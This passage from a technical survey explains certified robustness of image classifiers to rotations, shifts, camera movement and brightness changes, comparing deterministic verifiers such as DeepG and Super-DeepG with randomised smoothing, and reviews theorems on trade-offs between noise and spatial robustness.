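ObjectNet does not show how much of a classifier's error is due to viewpoint. It has no ImageNet-style photograph of the same object, such as an upright view of a tilted chair, for comparison, and its objects, rooms and phone cameras are new along with the angles. The objects are also often small and surrounded by clutter. When Ali Borji cropped the pictures to the object in a 2021 reanalysis, accuracy rose substantially, so part of the loss had little to do with pose. Editing a photograph's brightness, by contrast, changes one known number, so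 any change of label is due to the edit, but no lamp would have produced exactly the edited picture. Rendering allows an equally exact comparison and adds correct shadows, but the objects are artificial. Making an exact comparison with real objects requires photographing the same scene repeatedly while moving only the lamp or only the camera. This is slow, and the collections produced so far have about a thousand scenes, far too few to represent the variety of ImageNet.

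## Proving that one network withstands a range of transformations

A grid search can miss errors between its points, so only a certificate can show that a network withstands every angle in a range. Researchers could already certify networks on small norm balls when they turned to rotations, but, as the striped image showed, a norm ball has the wrong shape to represent a range of rotations.

### The ball around a shifted spot

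Suppose a row of pixels has one bright spot of value 0.8 and every other pixel has value 0.2. Moving the spot one pixel to the left changes two pixels by 0.6 each, so the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.6 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85. Erasing the spot changes one pixel by 0.6, so both norms are 0.6. Any ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball around the original row that contains the shifted copy therefore also contains a blank row, and a classifier that correctly tells spots from blanks cannot have a certificate for such a ball.

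The same thing happens with handwritten digits. Suppose a digit consists of n white pixels on black, and a rotation moves its strokes clear of their old places. That changes 2n pixels, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is √(2n). Any other digit with n white pixels differs from the original in at most 2n places, so an ℓ2 ball around the original that is large enough to contain the rotated digit also contains every such digit. The rotation need not be large, since 10° moves a point 10 pixels from the centre by 1.7 pixels, about the width of a thin stroke.

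Proofs for transformations therefore need a more precise description of the transformed images. Deterministic methods enclose these images in a narrow region and prove with certainty that the classifier gives the same label throughout that region. Probabilistic methods average the classifier's answers over random noise and prove, with high probability, that the averaged answer does not change.

### Two lines for every pixel

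Suppose the spot shifts left by a fraction t of a pixel, where t is from 0 to 1. Bilinear interpolation gives the left pixel the value 0.2 + 0.6t and the middle pixel 0.8 − 0.6t, so they always add up to 1. A classifier that reports a spot whenever the sum exceeds 0.9 is therefore right at every shift. The simplest enclosure can't prove this, because it gives each pixel its own interval, 0.2 to 0.8, and treats the pixels as independent, which allows sums from 0.4 to 1.6. Bounds that depend on t can prove it because they preserve the link between the two pixels.

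DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, computes such bounds for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. Cohen and colleagues, who built a faster version, describe how it works. The user splits the range of the parameter θ into intervals, and for each interval DeepG finds two straight lines that enclose the value p(θ) of each pixel:

A₁θ + B₁ ≤ p(θ) ≤ A₂θ + B₂

The method begins by sampling values of θ, transforming the image with each and fitting a lower and an upper line to the results. A solver minimises the average gap between the lower line and the results while keeping the line at or below all of them. It fits the upper line in the same way, keeping it at or above all of them.

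These lines can fail to bound the pixel's value between samples. If the spot can now shift by up to two pixels, the left pixel brightens from 0.2 to a peak of 0.8 at t = 1 as the spot arrives, then darkens to 0.2 as the spot moves on. With samples at t = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, the values are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The best upper line is flat at 0.5, which is 0.3 too low at the peak.

To correct the lines, DeepG computes a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change. In the example L is 0.6 per pixel of shift. Over an interval of width w, the curve can rise above the line by at most

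(excess at the midpoint) + L · w/2

For the whole range from 0 to 2, this gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Raising the line by that much puts it at 1.4, which is useless because no pixel exceeds 1. Cutting the range at t = 1 makes the excess at each midpoint zero and lowers the limit to 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The corrected line then lies at 0.8, the height of the peak. DeepG keeps cutting the piece with the largest possible excess until the remaining slack falls below a chosen tolerance.

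A network verifier then uses the lines to bound the network's output scores, working layer by layer. A weighted sum of straight lines is another straight line. The usual nonlinear step, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If its input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), which is also a straight line. Using this line in place of the ReLU loosens the bounds, and the looseness builds up with depth. The proof succeeds if the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other label's score. Otherwise the image remains undecided, because the network may fail or the bounds may be too loose.

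### Bent lines and narrow intervals

A single straight line on each side encloses too much area when a pixel's value rises and then falls. In the two-pixel shift, the lower line at 0.2 and the upper line at 0.8 enclose an area of 1.2, twice the area between the lower line and the true curve. Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side and take the lowest of the upper lines and the highest of the lower lines at each point. With the two upper lines 0.2 + 0.6t and 1.4 − 0.6t, the bound follows the peak exactly, leaving no surplus area. An upper bound of this kind can follow a peak but not a valley, so the method helps less when a pixel's value rises and falls many times.

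Batten and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound on 50 MNIST images, using one set of bounds for the whole range of each transformation. On a small convolutional network, bent lines raised the share of images verified from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10° and from 18% to 50% for shears. On a network with six fully connected layers, the researchers could verify almost none of the images. Their verifier, VENUS, solves an exact optimisation problem over the enclosed region, so it can also return a counterexample, an image in the region that the network misclassifies.

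Such a counterexample need not be a real transformed image. For a two-layer network under shearing, VENUS reported counterexamples for 80% of the images with straight lines and verified 26% with bent lines. These percentages total 106%, so at least 6% of the images had a reported counterexample that no allowed shear produces. A failure count from this kind of verifier can therefore exaggerate a network's weakness, unlike a count from a grid search.

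The choice of verifier can matter more than the shape of the bounds. For CIFAR-10 images under rotations of up to 2° combined with shears of up to 2%, DeepG certified 54.2%. Batten and colleagues certified 65.0% with straight-line bounds and a more exact verifier, and bent ones added one percentage point. They had split the range of transformations into four parts, which leaves less curvature in each for bent lines to follow.

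One can also split the interval further instead of bending the bounds. If the two-pixel shift is cut at t = 1, the pixel value follows a straight line on each half, and ordinary linear bounds are exact. But every interval needs its own bounds and its own run of the verifier, so splitting is worthwhile only if each run is fast.

Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues released in April 2026, makes each run fast by removing DeepG's step-by-step searches. They prove that the best line must touch at least one sampled value, since otherwise it could be moved closer to all of them, reducing the average gap. The program therefore uses a formula to compute the best slope through each sample and keeps the best line. For the correction, it cuts the interval into equal pieces from the start, using L and the tolerance to determine how many. A graphics processor can then handle all the pixels at once.

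The table gives results on the first 100 test images of each dataset for small networks that the DeepG team had trained adversarially. Accuracy on the same dataset varies between transformations because the networks differ.

| Transformation | Accuracy, unchanged | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30°, 6° intervals | 98% | 86% | 86% | 48.38 s | 1.14 s |
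| MNIST, rotation ±30°, 1° intervals | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel each way | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.93 s | 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10°, 1° intervals | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 s | 0.83 s |

The largest speed-up, 526 times, is for MNIST rotations in 1° intervals. This figure overstates the gain from the new formulas, because Super-DeepG ran on a GPU while DeepG, which does not support GPUs, ran on a CPU. Cohen and colleagues also note that DeepG took longer on their machine than its developers had reported. The practical gain is still large, since DeepG's forty minutes per CIFAR-10 image is too slow for most uses.

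Narrowing the intervals helped more than using piecewise linear bounds. With 6° intervals on MNIST, Batten and colleagues' piecewise linear method certified 91% of the images, and Super-DeepG certified 86%. With 1° intervals, Super-DeepG certified every image that the network classified correctly.

But very narrow intervals do not make up for a crude enclosure. FGV, a fast method that Rem Yang and colleagues published in 2022, bounds each operation in the rotation formula separately and passes plain intervals to the network. On the CIFAR-10 network above, it stopped improving at 23%, even with intervals of two millionths of a degree. FGV does much better on networks trained to suit it, where it certified 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images under the same rotations. Super-DeepG matched that result at about the same speed, but on MNIST, FGV was about 85 times faster.

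Cohen and colleagues also tested a pre-trained network from a 2024 verification competition on TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. The network was 59% accurate and had not been trained to withstand transformations. Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images for rotations of up to 5°, using intervals of 0.02°, and 48% for shears of up to 2%. These rates show that proof is much harder on larger images.

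### Turning and moving the camera

Rotating a flat picture imitates a camera that rolls about its line of sight. A camera that turns sideways also changes the perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended Batten and colleagues' method to these movements. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway. It sends a point (u, v) to

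u′ = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

v′ = (h₄u + h₅v + h₆) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

where the nine numbers h depend on the camera's position and direction. In rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, the denominator is always 1. In a change of perspective it varies across the picture, which makes distant parts of the surface look smaller.

If the denominator reached zero, the mapping would be undefined and no Lipschitz constant would exist. Durand and colleagues calculated that, for the images they used, a sideways turn causes this only at about 72° or more. The largest turn they tested was 20°. For most camera movements the scene must be flat, because the method does not account for objects hiding one another as the viewpoint changes. If the camera turns without its centre moving, the formula holds for any scene.

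They also made the existing method more efficient. For flat rotations of 5°, their version cut the running time on CIFAR-10 by 89%, and for rotations of 20° it enclosed about 7% less area. With the new camera movements, the share of images certified fell quickly as the range grew. On an MNIST network, they certified 76% of images for sideways turns of up to 1°, 57% for 3°, 25% for 5° and none for 10°. On a network for German traffic signs, they certified no images for any of the six movements they tried. For a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible to an approaching aircraft, they certified 16% of images under camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% under turns of 1°.

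Durand and colleagues may be right that the networks are vulnerable to camera movement, but the low certified rates they cite are weak evidence for it. They didn't split the ranges into smaller intervals, and on MNIST rotations narrower intervals alone had raised Super-DeepG's certified rate from 86% to 98%. Many of the traffic-sign runs also reached the time limit without an answer. A search for camera turns that change the label would show how much of the shortfall comes from the networks and how much from the proofs.

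### Voting under random noise

Deterministic verifiers trace bounds through every layer. For the networks commonly used on ImageNet, this becomes too slow or the bounds become too loose. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in 2019, for ℓ2 balls. They build a smoothed classifier g from a classifier f, where g(x) is the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel of x.

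Let p be the probability of the most common label and q that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R is 1.28σ.

The guarantee holds because a small change to x moves the centre of the noise only slightly, so the noisy copies of the old and new images largely overlap. The worst possible f for a given p and q has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even for this f, the most common label stays the same until the change reaches length R.

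Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so a tester runs f on many noisy copies and derives a lower limit on p that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and the number of copies limits the radius R. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p at that confidence is about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.8σ.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, added noise to the parameters of a transformation instead of the pixels. Their g(x) is the label that f gives most often to T(x; β), the transformed image, when β is drawn from a Gaussian. The formula for R is the same, but R now limits the transformation's parameters. With σ = 30° and p = 0.9, it would cover rotations of up to 38°, however far the rotated image is from the original in pixel space.

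This step requires that transforming an image by γ and then by β gives exactly the same image as transforming it once by γ + β. Transforming the input then only moves the centre of the noise.

### Changes that add up and changes that don't

Brightness meets the condition. Adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Gaussian blur meets it too, if one measures a blur by its squared radius. With contrast the parameters no longer simply add, but two changes in a row still amount to one. In the notation of Li and colleagues, a change (k₁, b₁) followed by (k₂, b₂) gives

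e^(k₂) · (e^(k₁)(x + b₁) + b₂) = e^(k₁ + k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂)

which is a single change of contrast and brightness. Li and colleagues call such transformations resolvable and derive a certified range for them from the same kind of argument. On ImageNet they certified 70.0% of photographs for brightness changes of up to 40%, and 61.4% when contrast could change by up to 40% as well.

The brightness rule holds only because Li and colleagues let pixel values leave the range from 0 to 1. If a pixel of 0.9 gains 0.3, is cut off at 1 and then loses 0.3, it ends at 0.7 instead of returning to 0.9. Overexposed photographs lose detail in this way, so the certificate does not cover them.

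Interpolation breaks the condition for rotations and fractional shifts. Shifting the row 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 half a pixel to the left spreads the bright middle pixel over two pixels of 0.5. Shifting the result back half a pixel makes the middle three pixels 0.35, 0.5 and 0.35. The shifts add up to zero, but the final row differs from the original by 0.37 in the ℓ2 norm. Whole-pixel shifts avoid the problem if reflection fills the border.

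### Smoothing twice

Fischer and colleagues repair the mismatch with a second layer of smoothing. Suppose the difference between rotating twice and rotating once never exceeds a distance E in the ℓ2 norm:

‖T(T(x; γ); β) − T(x; γ + β)‖₂ ≤ E

The method first smooths the network with pixel noise, so that changes of length up to E cannot alter its answer. The smoothed classifier therefore gives the same label to an image rotated twice as to one rotated once by the total angle. Smoothing this classifier again over random angles then gives a certified range of rotations in degrees.

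Finding E takes the most work. For each random angle β, the program computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over all rotations γ that an attacker might use, then uses these values to bound the difference. Blurring the picture and masking its edges make the difference smaller. The certificate holds with 99% confidence.

Fischer and colleagues computed E in three ways, which give different guarantees. The tightest uses the original test image. Another uses the training images to choose a single value of E that covers nearly all of them. The third uses only the rotated image. Each of its pixels is a weighted average of four pixels in the unknown original, so its value limits the values those four could have had. In their example, where the angle is between 23° and 26°, one pixel of the original must have had a value between 0.73 and 1.

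With E computed from each test image, they certified 90% of MNIST digits and 22% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30°. The two layers of noise require two million runs of the network for each MNIST image, with 10,000 noisy copies at each of 200 random angles.

Bounding the difference over every γ took too long for ImageNet, so Fischer and colleagues tried ten random values instead. The 16% they report for 30° is therefore valid only against random rotations. Using a single E for all pictures involves a further trade-off. Raising E from 0.95 to 1.35 increased the share of ImageNet pictures it covered from 75% to 99%, but lowered certified accuracy at 30° from 12% to 6%. These are corrected figures, because a programming error affected the ones first published.

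Fischer and colleagues also tried smoothing over angles without a second layer or a proof. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy on photographs rotated by the worst of 100 random angles from 56% to 76%, with no retraining. The test was probably easier than the one Engstrom and colleagues used for voting, where the results look worse, because Fischer and colleagues ran the smoothed and unsmoothed classifiers on the same rotated pictures and seem to have chosen the angles to fool the unsmoothed one.

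### A chain of small balls

TSS, the method of Li and colleagues, needs only one layer of noise for rotations. It rotates the image to many sampled angles α₁, …, αₙ and uses pixel noise to certify a small ℓ2 ball around each rotated copy. If the balls overlap along the whole curve of rotated images, the proof covers every angle. The condition is

max over α of ( min over i of ‖T(x; α) − T(x; αᵢ)‖₂ ) < R

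with R the smallest certified radius among the sampled copies, all of which must receive the same label.

The bright spot shows why this works when a single large ball fails. Shifting the image by one pixel moves it 0.85 in the ℓ2 norm. With samples at shifts of 0, 0.5 and 1, every shift lies within a quarter of a pixel of a sample, or 0.21 in the norm. Noise with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9 gives R = 0.32, so the balls around the samples cover every shift. The blank row is at least 0.42 from each sample, so none of the balls contains it.

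To prove that there are no wider gaps, Li and colleagues sample each gap more finely and use a Lipschitz constant to bound what might happen between these finer samples, as DeepG does for a pixel. This part doesn't involve the network, so it can use many samples without much computation, and the results apply to any classifier. The network runs only on noisy copies of the main samples.

The next table gives their results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The attacks are the stronger ones they tried, so the smoothed classifier's true worst-case accuracy lies between the first two columns of figures, unless a certificate is wrong, which is unlikely.

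| Transformation | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, under attack | Standard network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, additive ℓ2 up to 0.05 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 14.0% |

According to Li and colleagues, the 30.4% for rotations was the first certified result of its kind on full-size ImageNet. Unlike the 16% of Fischer and colleagues, it holds for every angle in the range. But the smoothed classifier did no better than the standard network when attacked with rotations, and it did considerably worse under scaling. On CIFAR-10, TSS both gave a proof for rotations and made the classifier more robust to them. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 63.6% for rotations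 of up to 30°, while attacks reduced the standard classifier's accuracy to 21.4%.

The last row combines transformations with an additive perturbation, to allow for an attacker who does not rotate the picture precisely. But the ℓ2 limit of 0.05 is very small, because changing one colour value of one pixel by 13 of its 255 steps reaches that limit.

GSmooth, which Zhongkai Hao and colleagues presented in 2022, extends smoothing to transformations that lack a convenient formula, such as zoom blur and pixelation. It trains a neural network to imitate the transformation. That network converts the transformation's parameters into a list of numbers and adds it to a similar list computed from the image. Transformations therefore combine by addition at that point, even if they don't in the image itself, and adding noise there gives a certificate. The certificate covers the imitation, and extending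 it to the real transformation requires a limit on the imitation's error, which is hard to establish for untested images.

In papers from 2022 to 2024, Hanjiang Hu and colleagues extended smoothing to certify classifiers against camera movement. Durand and colleagues point out that this approach requires a point cloud, a set of measured positions in three dimensions, for every scene. Their own formulas need only the camera's geometry and a flat surface.

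### What each guarantee covers

The methods prove different things, so their percentages do not form a single ranking.

| Method | Classifier covered | Strength of the proof | Needs the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG, Super-DeepG, bent lines, homographies | The network itself | Certain | Yes |
| TSS | A smoothed version | 99.9% confidence | Yes |
| Fischer and colleagues, E from the test image | A smoothed version | 99% confidence | Yes |
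| Fischer and colleagues, one E for all pictures | A smoothed version | 99% confidence, for the share of pictures that E covers | No |
| Fischer and colleagues, E from the rotated image | A smoothed version | 99% confidence | No |

A certificate for a smoothed classifier does not apply to the network inside it, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the smoothed version, which runs the network many times per prediction. A deterministic certificate applies to the network itself, which needs only one run per prediction once it has been certified.

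The last column matters once a classifier is in use, because a camera may supply a picture that is already tilted, with no upright original available. For norm balls, if the classifier gives one label throughout a ball around the received image, and the original lies inside that ball, the two share a label. For rotations, Fischer and colleagues point out that turning the received image back doesn't recover the original, because interpolation has altered it. A proof around the received image therefore doesn't guarantee that the original gets the same label.

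Most of these methods thus measure a rate on a test set, which a user can expect to hold on average for similar pictures. Fischer and colleagues' other two variants can check a single incoming picture. In one trial with a single E for all pictures, they tested 100 MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30°. For 91 of them, they certified that the label was correct and the same as for the unrotated digit.

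Even when the proof for each test image is certain, the rate still has sampling error. Super-DeepG's 65% on CIFAR-10 comes from 100 images, so the rate for all similar images could plausibly lie between 55% and 74%. TSS's 30.4% comes from 500 photographs, which gives a range of about 26% to 35%.

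## Theorems on whether one classifier can have both kinds of robustness

A network that withstands noise but fails under rotation may have been trained the wrong way. Several researchers have tried to prove that, for some data or some types of classifier, no training can produce both kinds of robustness. Nobody can write down the probability distribution of photographs, so the theorems concern artificial data simple enough to analyse. The more closely those data resemble real photographs, the more relevant the theorems are.

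### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) adopts a distribution that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had used to study how robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy. Each "image" is a list of d + 1 numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

- The strong feature x₀ comes from a bell curve centred on y, with standard deviation 1/α.
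- Each of the d weak features comes from a bell curve centred on yη, with standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d.

With α = 2 and d = 200, η is only 0.14, so a single weak feature is nearly useless. But the sum of all 200 is on average two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The strong feature alone is equally accurate. A classifier can therefore predict the label from either the strong feature or the sum of the weak ones, and each attack makes one of these methods fail.

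The ℓ∞ attacker may change every number by 2η, or 0.28. This is enough to move the centre of each weak feature from yη to −yη, its centre under the other label. The strong feature's average only falls from 1 to 0.72, which is still on the correct side, so a classifier that relies on that feature alone has an error rate of at most 8%.

The spatial attacker rotates and shifts the image, whose features are laid out on a grid. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them has no effect, and the attack matters only because it moves the strong feature to one of N positions. With shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, N is 7 × 7, or 49. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions and adds up the remaining features has an error rate of at most 5%.

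No single classifier can do well against both attackers. Suppose the correct label is +1. Weak features vary so much that about ten of the 48 near the strong feature will lie between −1.5 and −0.5 by chance. The spatial attacker puts one of these in the strong feature's place and moves the strong feature among the other weak features, where it barely stands out. The result looks like an image with a strong feature of about −1 and weak features that favour +1. An ℓ∞ attacker can produce the same combination from an image labelled −1 by making its weak features favour +1. The classifier thus receives nearly identical inputs that need opposite labels, so making it more robust to one attacker makes it less robust to the other.

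Tramèr and Boneh's theorem puts a limit on the average of the two worst-case error rates:

(error under ℓ∞ attack + error under spatial attack) / 2 ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N)

When N is large, no classifier does much better than one that always answers +1, which has an average error of exactly 1/2. The term 1/√N shrinks as N grows because it becomes harder to tell a set of N features with one strong member from a set of weak ones.

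The notation O(1/√N) means at most C/√N, where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for N = 49. If C were 1, the bound would be 0.36, and if C were 3.5, it would be zero and rule out nothing. Tramèr and Boneh instead estimated the limit from 100,000 random samples, for α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features. Separate classifiers can keep the error below 10% against each attack, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

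They also proved a bound of exactly 1/2 for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norm balls (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). The conflict therefore arises whenever each attack can overturn the features that are robust to the other, even if neither attack is a geometric transformation.

### Features with a shape

The proof works only if the arrangement of the weak features carries no information about the class, but in photographs the arrangement carries most of that information. The outline of a horse, for example, covers hundreds of pixels, survives a small amount of noise, and is still the outline of a horse after a shift of 3 pixels. Chance patterns in the background will not replace it with the outline of a car.

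Shifts of real images also tend to be detectable. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the usual test on CIFAR-10 fills the strip vacated by the shift with black. A program could send every image with such a strip to a network trained on rotations and shifts, and every other image to one trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. Its average error would be the lowest possible with those two networks, which the theorem rules out for the artificial data.

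People correctly label photographs with faint noise and photographs with a slight tilt, so some rule with both kinds of robustness must exist for real pictures, at least within the usual limits. But a network may not be able to learn it from the available data. Tramèr and Boneh describe their distribution as much simpler than real data and say that it is not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current networks rely on superficial statistics that share some properties with the artificial features. Only experiments can test this hypothesis, because it concerns what networks learn.

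### A small shift and a little noise together

Each attacker in the theorem makes only one kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who combines the two, using a fraction β of the spatial budget and a fraction 1 − β of the noise budget.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An attacker who mixes perturbations from two norm balls does no better against it than one who uses only the more effective of the two, because the mixture's effect on the score is a weighted average of the separate effects. Mixing noise with a spatial change can be much more effective than using either alone, because halving the allowed shift need not halve its effect on the score.

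In an example from the proof, a positive score means a correct label, and full-strength noise can lower the score by at most 1. An image has a score of 1.1, and the most damaging move of its strong feature, to the adjacent position, also lowers the score by 1. Either change alone leaves a score of 0.1, so the label stays correct. But the move uses only 2/49 of the spatial budget, which leaves room for noise at 47/49 of full strength. Together they lower the score to 1.1 − 1 − 0.96 = −0.86, and the label flips.

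This proves that mixing is strictly stronger against a linear classifier whose weights are all positive and largest for the strong feature. It does not show how much stronger, since images like the one in the example may be rare, but Tramèr and Boneh also found a gap in trained networks. So a classifier that passes separate tests for rotation and noise may still fail on an image that is slightly rotated and slightly noisy. Separate certificates would not cover such images either, so the combined guarantee that Li and colleagues gave for rotation, brightness and a small additive perturbation needed its own proof.

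For nonlinear classifiers, combining perturbations from even two norm balls can be a stronger attack than choosing one or the other. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a case in which one classifier has at most 35% error when the attacker must choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, but every classifier has at least 50% error when the attacker may mix them.

### A pattern that shifts out of step

In Tramèr and Boneh's data, a classifier that adds up the weak features loses no accuracy under a random rearrangement. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) wanted data on which ordinary random shifts reduce accuracy, so they gave the weak features a pattern. Their theorem concerns accuracy under random transformations, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's concerns worst-case accuracy.

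The pattern is a list c of d values, each +1 or −1. Weak feature t is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2cₜy/√d, so it tends to have the same sign as the label y when cₜ = +1 and the opposite sign when cₜ = −1. A classifier that uses the pattern multiplies each weak feature by cₜ before adding them up, and is right 97.7% of the time. The transformation shifts the weak features cyclically by a multiple of m places and leaves the strong feature x₀ where it is. With m = d/4, this imitates rotating an image by multiples of 90° about a fixed central pixel.

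After such a move the classifier's signs no longer fit. With the pattern + + − −, a shift by one place gives − + + −, which agrees with the original in two places and disagrees in two, so the contributions cancel. To guarantee enough disagreement in long lists, Kamath and colleagues took the pattern from a cyclic code, a device from the theory of error correction. All the sequences in the code are shifted copies of one sequence, and any two of them differ in at least 3/8 of their places. A shift then leaves at most 5/8 − 3/8, or a quarter, of the signal, and if the strong feature is nearly useless, accuracy falls to about 69% or lower. (Kamath and colleagues give a looser limit of 85%.)

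The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, so p is its reliability. The ℓ∞ attacker may change each number by 4/√d. Kamath and colleagues' Theorem 2 amounts to

adversarial accuracy ≤ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) × spatial accuracy

The attacker reverses every weak feature. If an image's strong feature is right, the attacked image looks just like an untouched image of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. In both cases the strong and weak features disagree, which happens in a share 1 − p of untouched images and a share p of attacked ones. A classifier that labels these untouched images correctly therefore mislabels the attacked images that look like them.

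The theorem's limit on adversarial accuracy depends on p. The middle column below gives this limit for a classifier with 95% spatial accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the strong feature. This accuracy is the same under random shifts and under attack, because shifts leave that feature in place and, for d above 16, the attack is too small to change its sign.

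| Reliability p | Limit on adversarial accuracy at 95% spatial accuracy | Strong feature only, both accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 59.3% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 89.4% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 99.0% | 99% |

The two kinds of robustness cannot both be high when p is close to 0.5. At p = 0.99, however, a single very simple classifier has 99% of each, so Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that they cannot both be high does not hold in general.

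The conflict starts only when a classifier has to be more accurate than its strong feature, and it is then more severe than the theorem's formula suggests. For example, if p = 0.9, a classifier with 95% spatial accuracy must be right on at least half of the images whose strong feature is wrong. It must therefore follow the weak features on at least half of the images where the two kinds of feature disagree. Under attack, they disagree on 90% of images, and following the weak features on half of these causes errors on 45% of all images. On the other 10%, both kinds of feature indicate the wrong class. Adversarial accuracy is then at most 45%, about half of what the formula allows.

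Whether one classifier can have both kinds of robustness therefore depends on whether photographs contain a feature that is highly reliable and unaffected by noise and movement. Human performance suggests that they do, but the theory gives no value of p for real photographs. The construction also unrealistically places this feature in one central pixel that no transformation can move. Its circular moves need no interpolation, unlike rotations by 20°.

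In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, one kind of robustness declines gradually as training for the other intensifies. The theorem fixes the size of the attack and does not model training. In the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, they also acknowledge that how to derive the gradual decline remains an open question.

### Shift invariance and the mean of an image

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, looked at invariance itself. They began with a linear classifier that gives every cyclic shift of a training image the same label. Take an image with three pixels a, b and c. Its three shifts have the scores

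w₁a + w₂b + w₃c

w₁b + w₂c + w₃a

w₁c + w₂a + w₃b

Across the three scores, each weight multiplies each pixel once, so the scores add up to (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)(a + b + c). Their average is the sum of the weights times the mean of the image. If all three scores lie on the same side of the classifier's threshold, so does their average. Two images with the same mean have the same average score, so they must get the same label, however different they look. The same argument works for d pixels.

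It also limits how far apart the classes can be. If the weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1, their sum is at most √d, so the gap between two images of different classes is at most √d times the difference between their mean pixel values. The classifier reaches this limit when all its weights are equal, in which case it measures average brightness.

Singla and colleagues apply this to a very simple task, telling a white dot from a black one. Each image has d pixels, all 0 except for one dot, which is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. If the dot is always in the same place, the two images are 2 apart in the ℓ2 norm, and the best boundary lies halfway, at a distance of 1 from each. An attacker has to erase the dot to reach it. If the linear classifier must also treat all shifted copies of an image alike, it can use only the mean pixel value, which is 1/d for one class and −1/d for the other. The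 distance to the boundary then falls to 1/√d, or 0.031 for d = 1,024. The attacker can now reach the boundary from the white-dot image by darkening every pixel by 1/1,024. If −1 is black and +1 is white, that is an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, and the white dot is still clearly visible.

Such a linear classifier would be useless for photographs, because horses and stop signs do not differ reliably in average brightness. The result matters only if neural networks behave similarly, and Singla and colleagues proved that they do in one special case. They used the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training amounts to a formula that compares a new image with each training image. Their networks have two layers and no constant terms, and are trained on one image and its negative. Under these conditions, the nonlinear parts of the formula cancel. A fully connected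 network, in which every unit receives every pixel, learns a boundary whose distance from the training images does not depend on d. A convolutional network that averages its responses over all positions learns the fragile boundary based on the mean. In a test with dots, networks of ordinary width had distances close to these two values.

A nonlinear shift-invariant classifier can have a boundary farther from the images than a linear one can. An image with a white dot and an image with a black dot in a different place are √2 apart, so the boundary of a shift-invariant classifier can lie up to 0.71 from each. One nonlinear rule reaches this distance for images of any size. It adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and takes the sign of the sum, which doesn't depend on the dot's position. In the dot example, invariance alone therefore reduces the distance from 1 to 0.71, and requiring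 the rule to be linear as well reduces it to 0.031.

In one of Singla and colleagues' tests, shift invariance increased robustness instead of reducing it. They built classes out of sine and cosine waves, all with a mean of zero, so no linear shift-invariant classifier could separate them. A shift-invariant network could, and with 50 waves, fooling it took an average ℓ2 change of 0.272, against 0.129 for a fully connected network. Shifting a wave produces only a mixture of the sine and cosine already in the data, whereas the shifted copies of a dot point in d different directions. Singla and colleagues tentatively suggest that invariance reduces robustness when shifted copies spread the data over more dimensions and so bring the classes closer together. The theorems also assume perfect invariance to cyclic shifts, which most networks used on photographs lack, even if they blur before subsampling.

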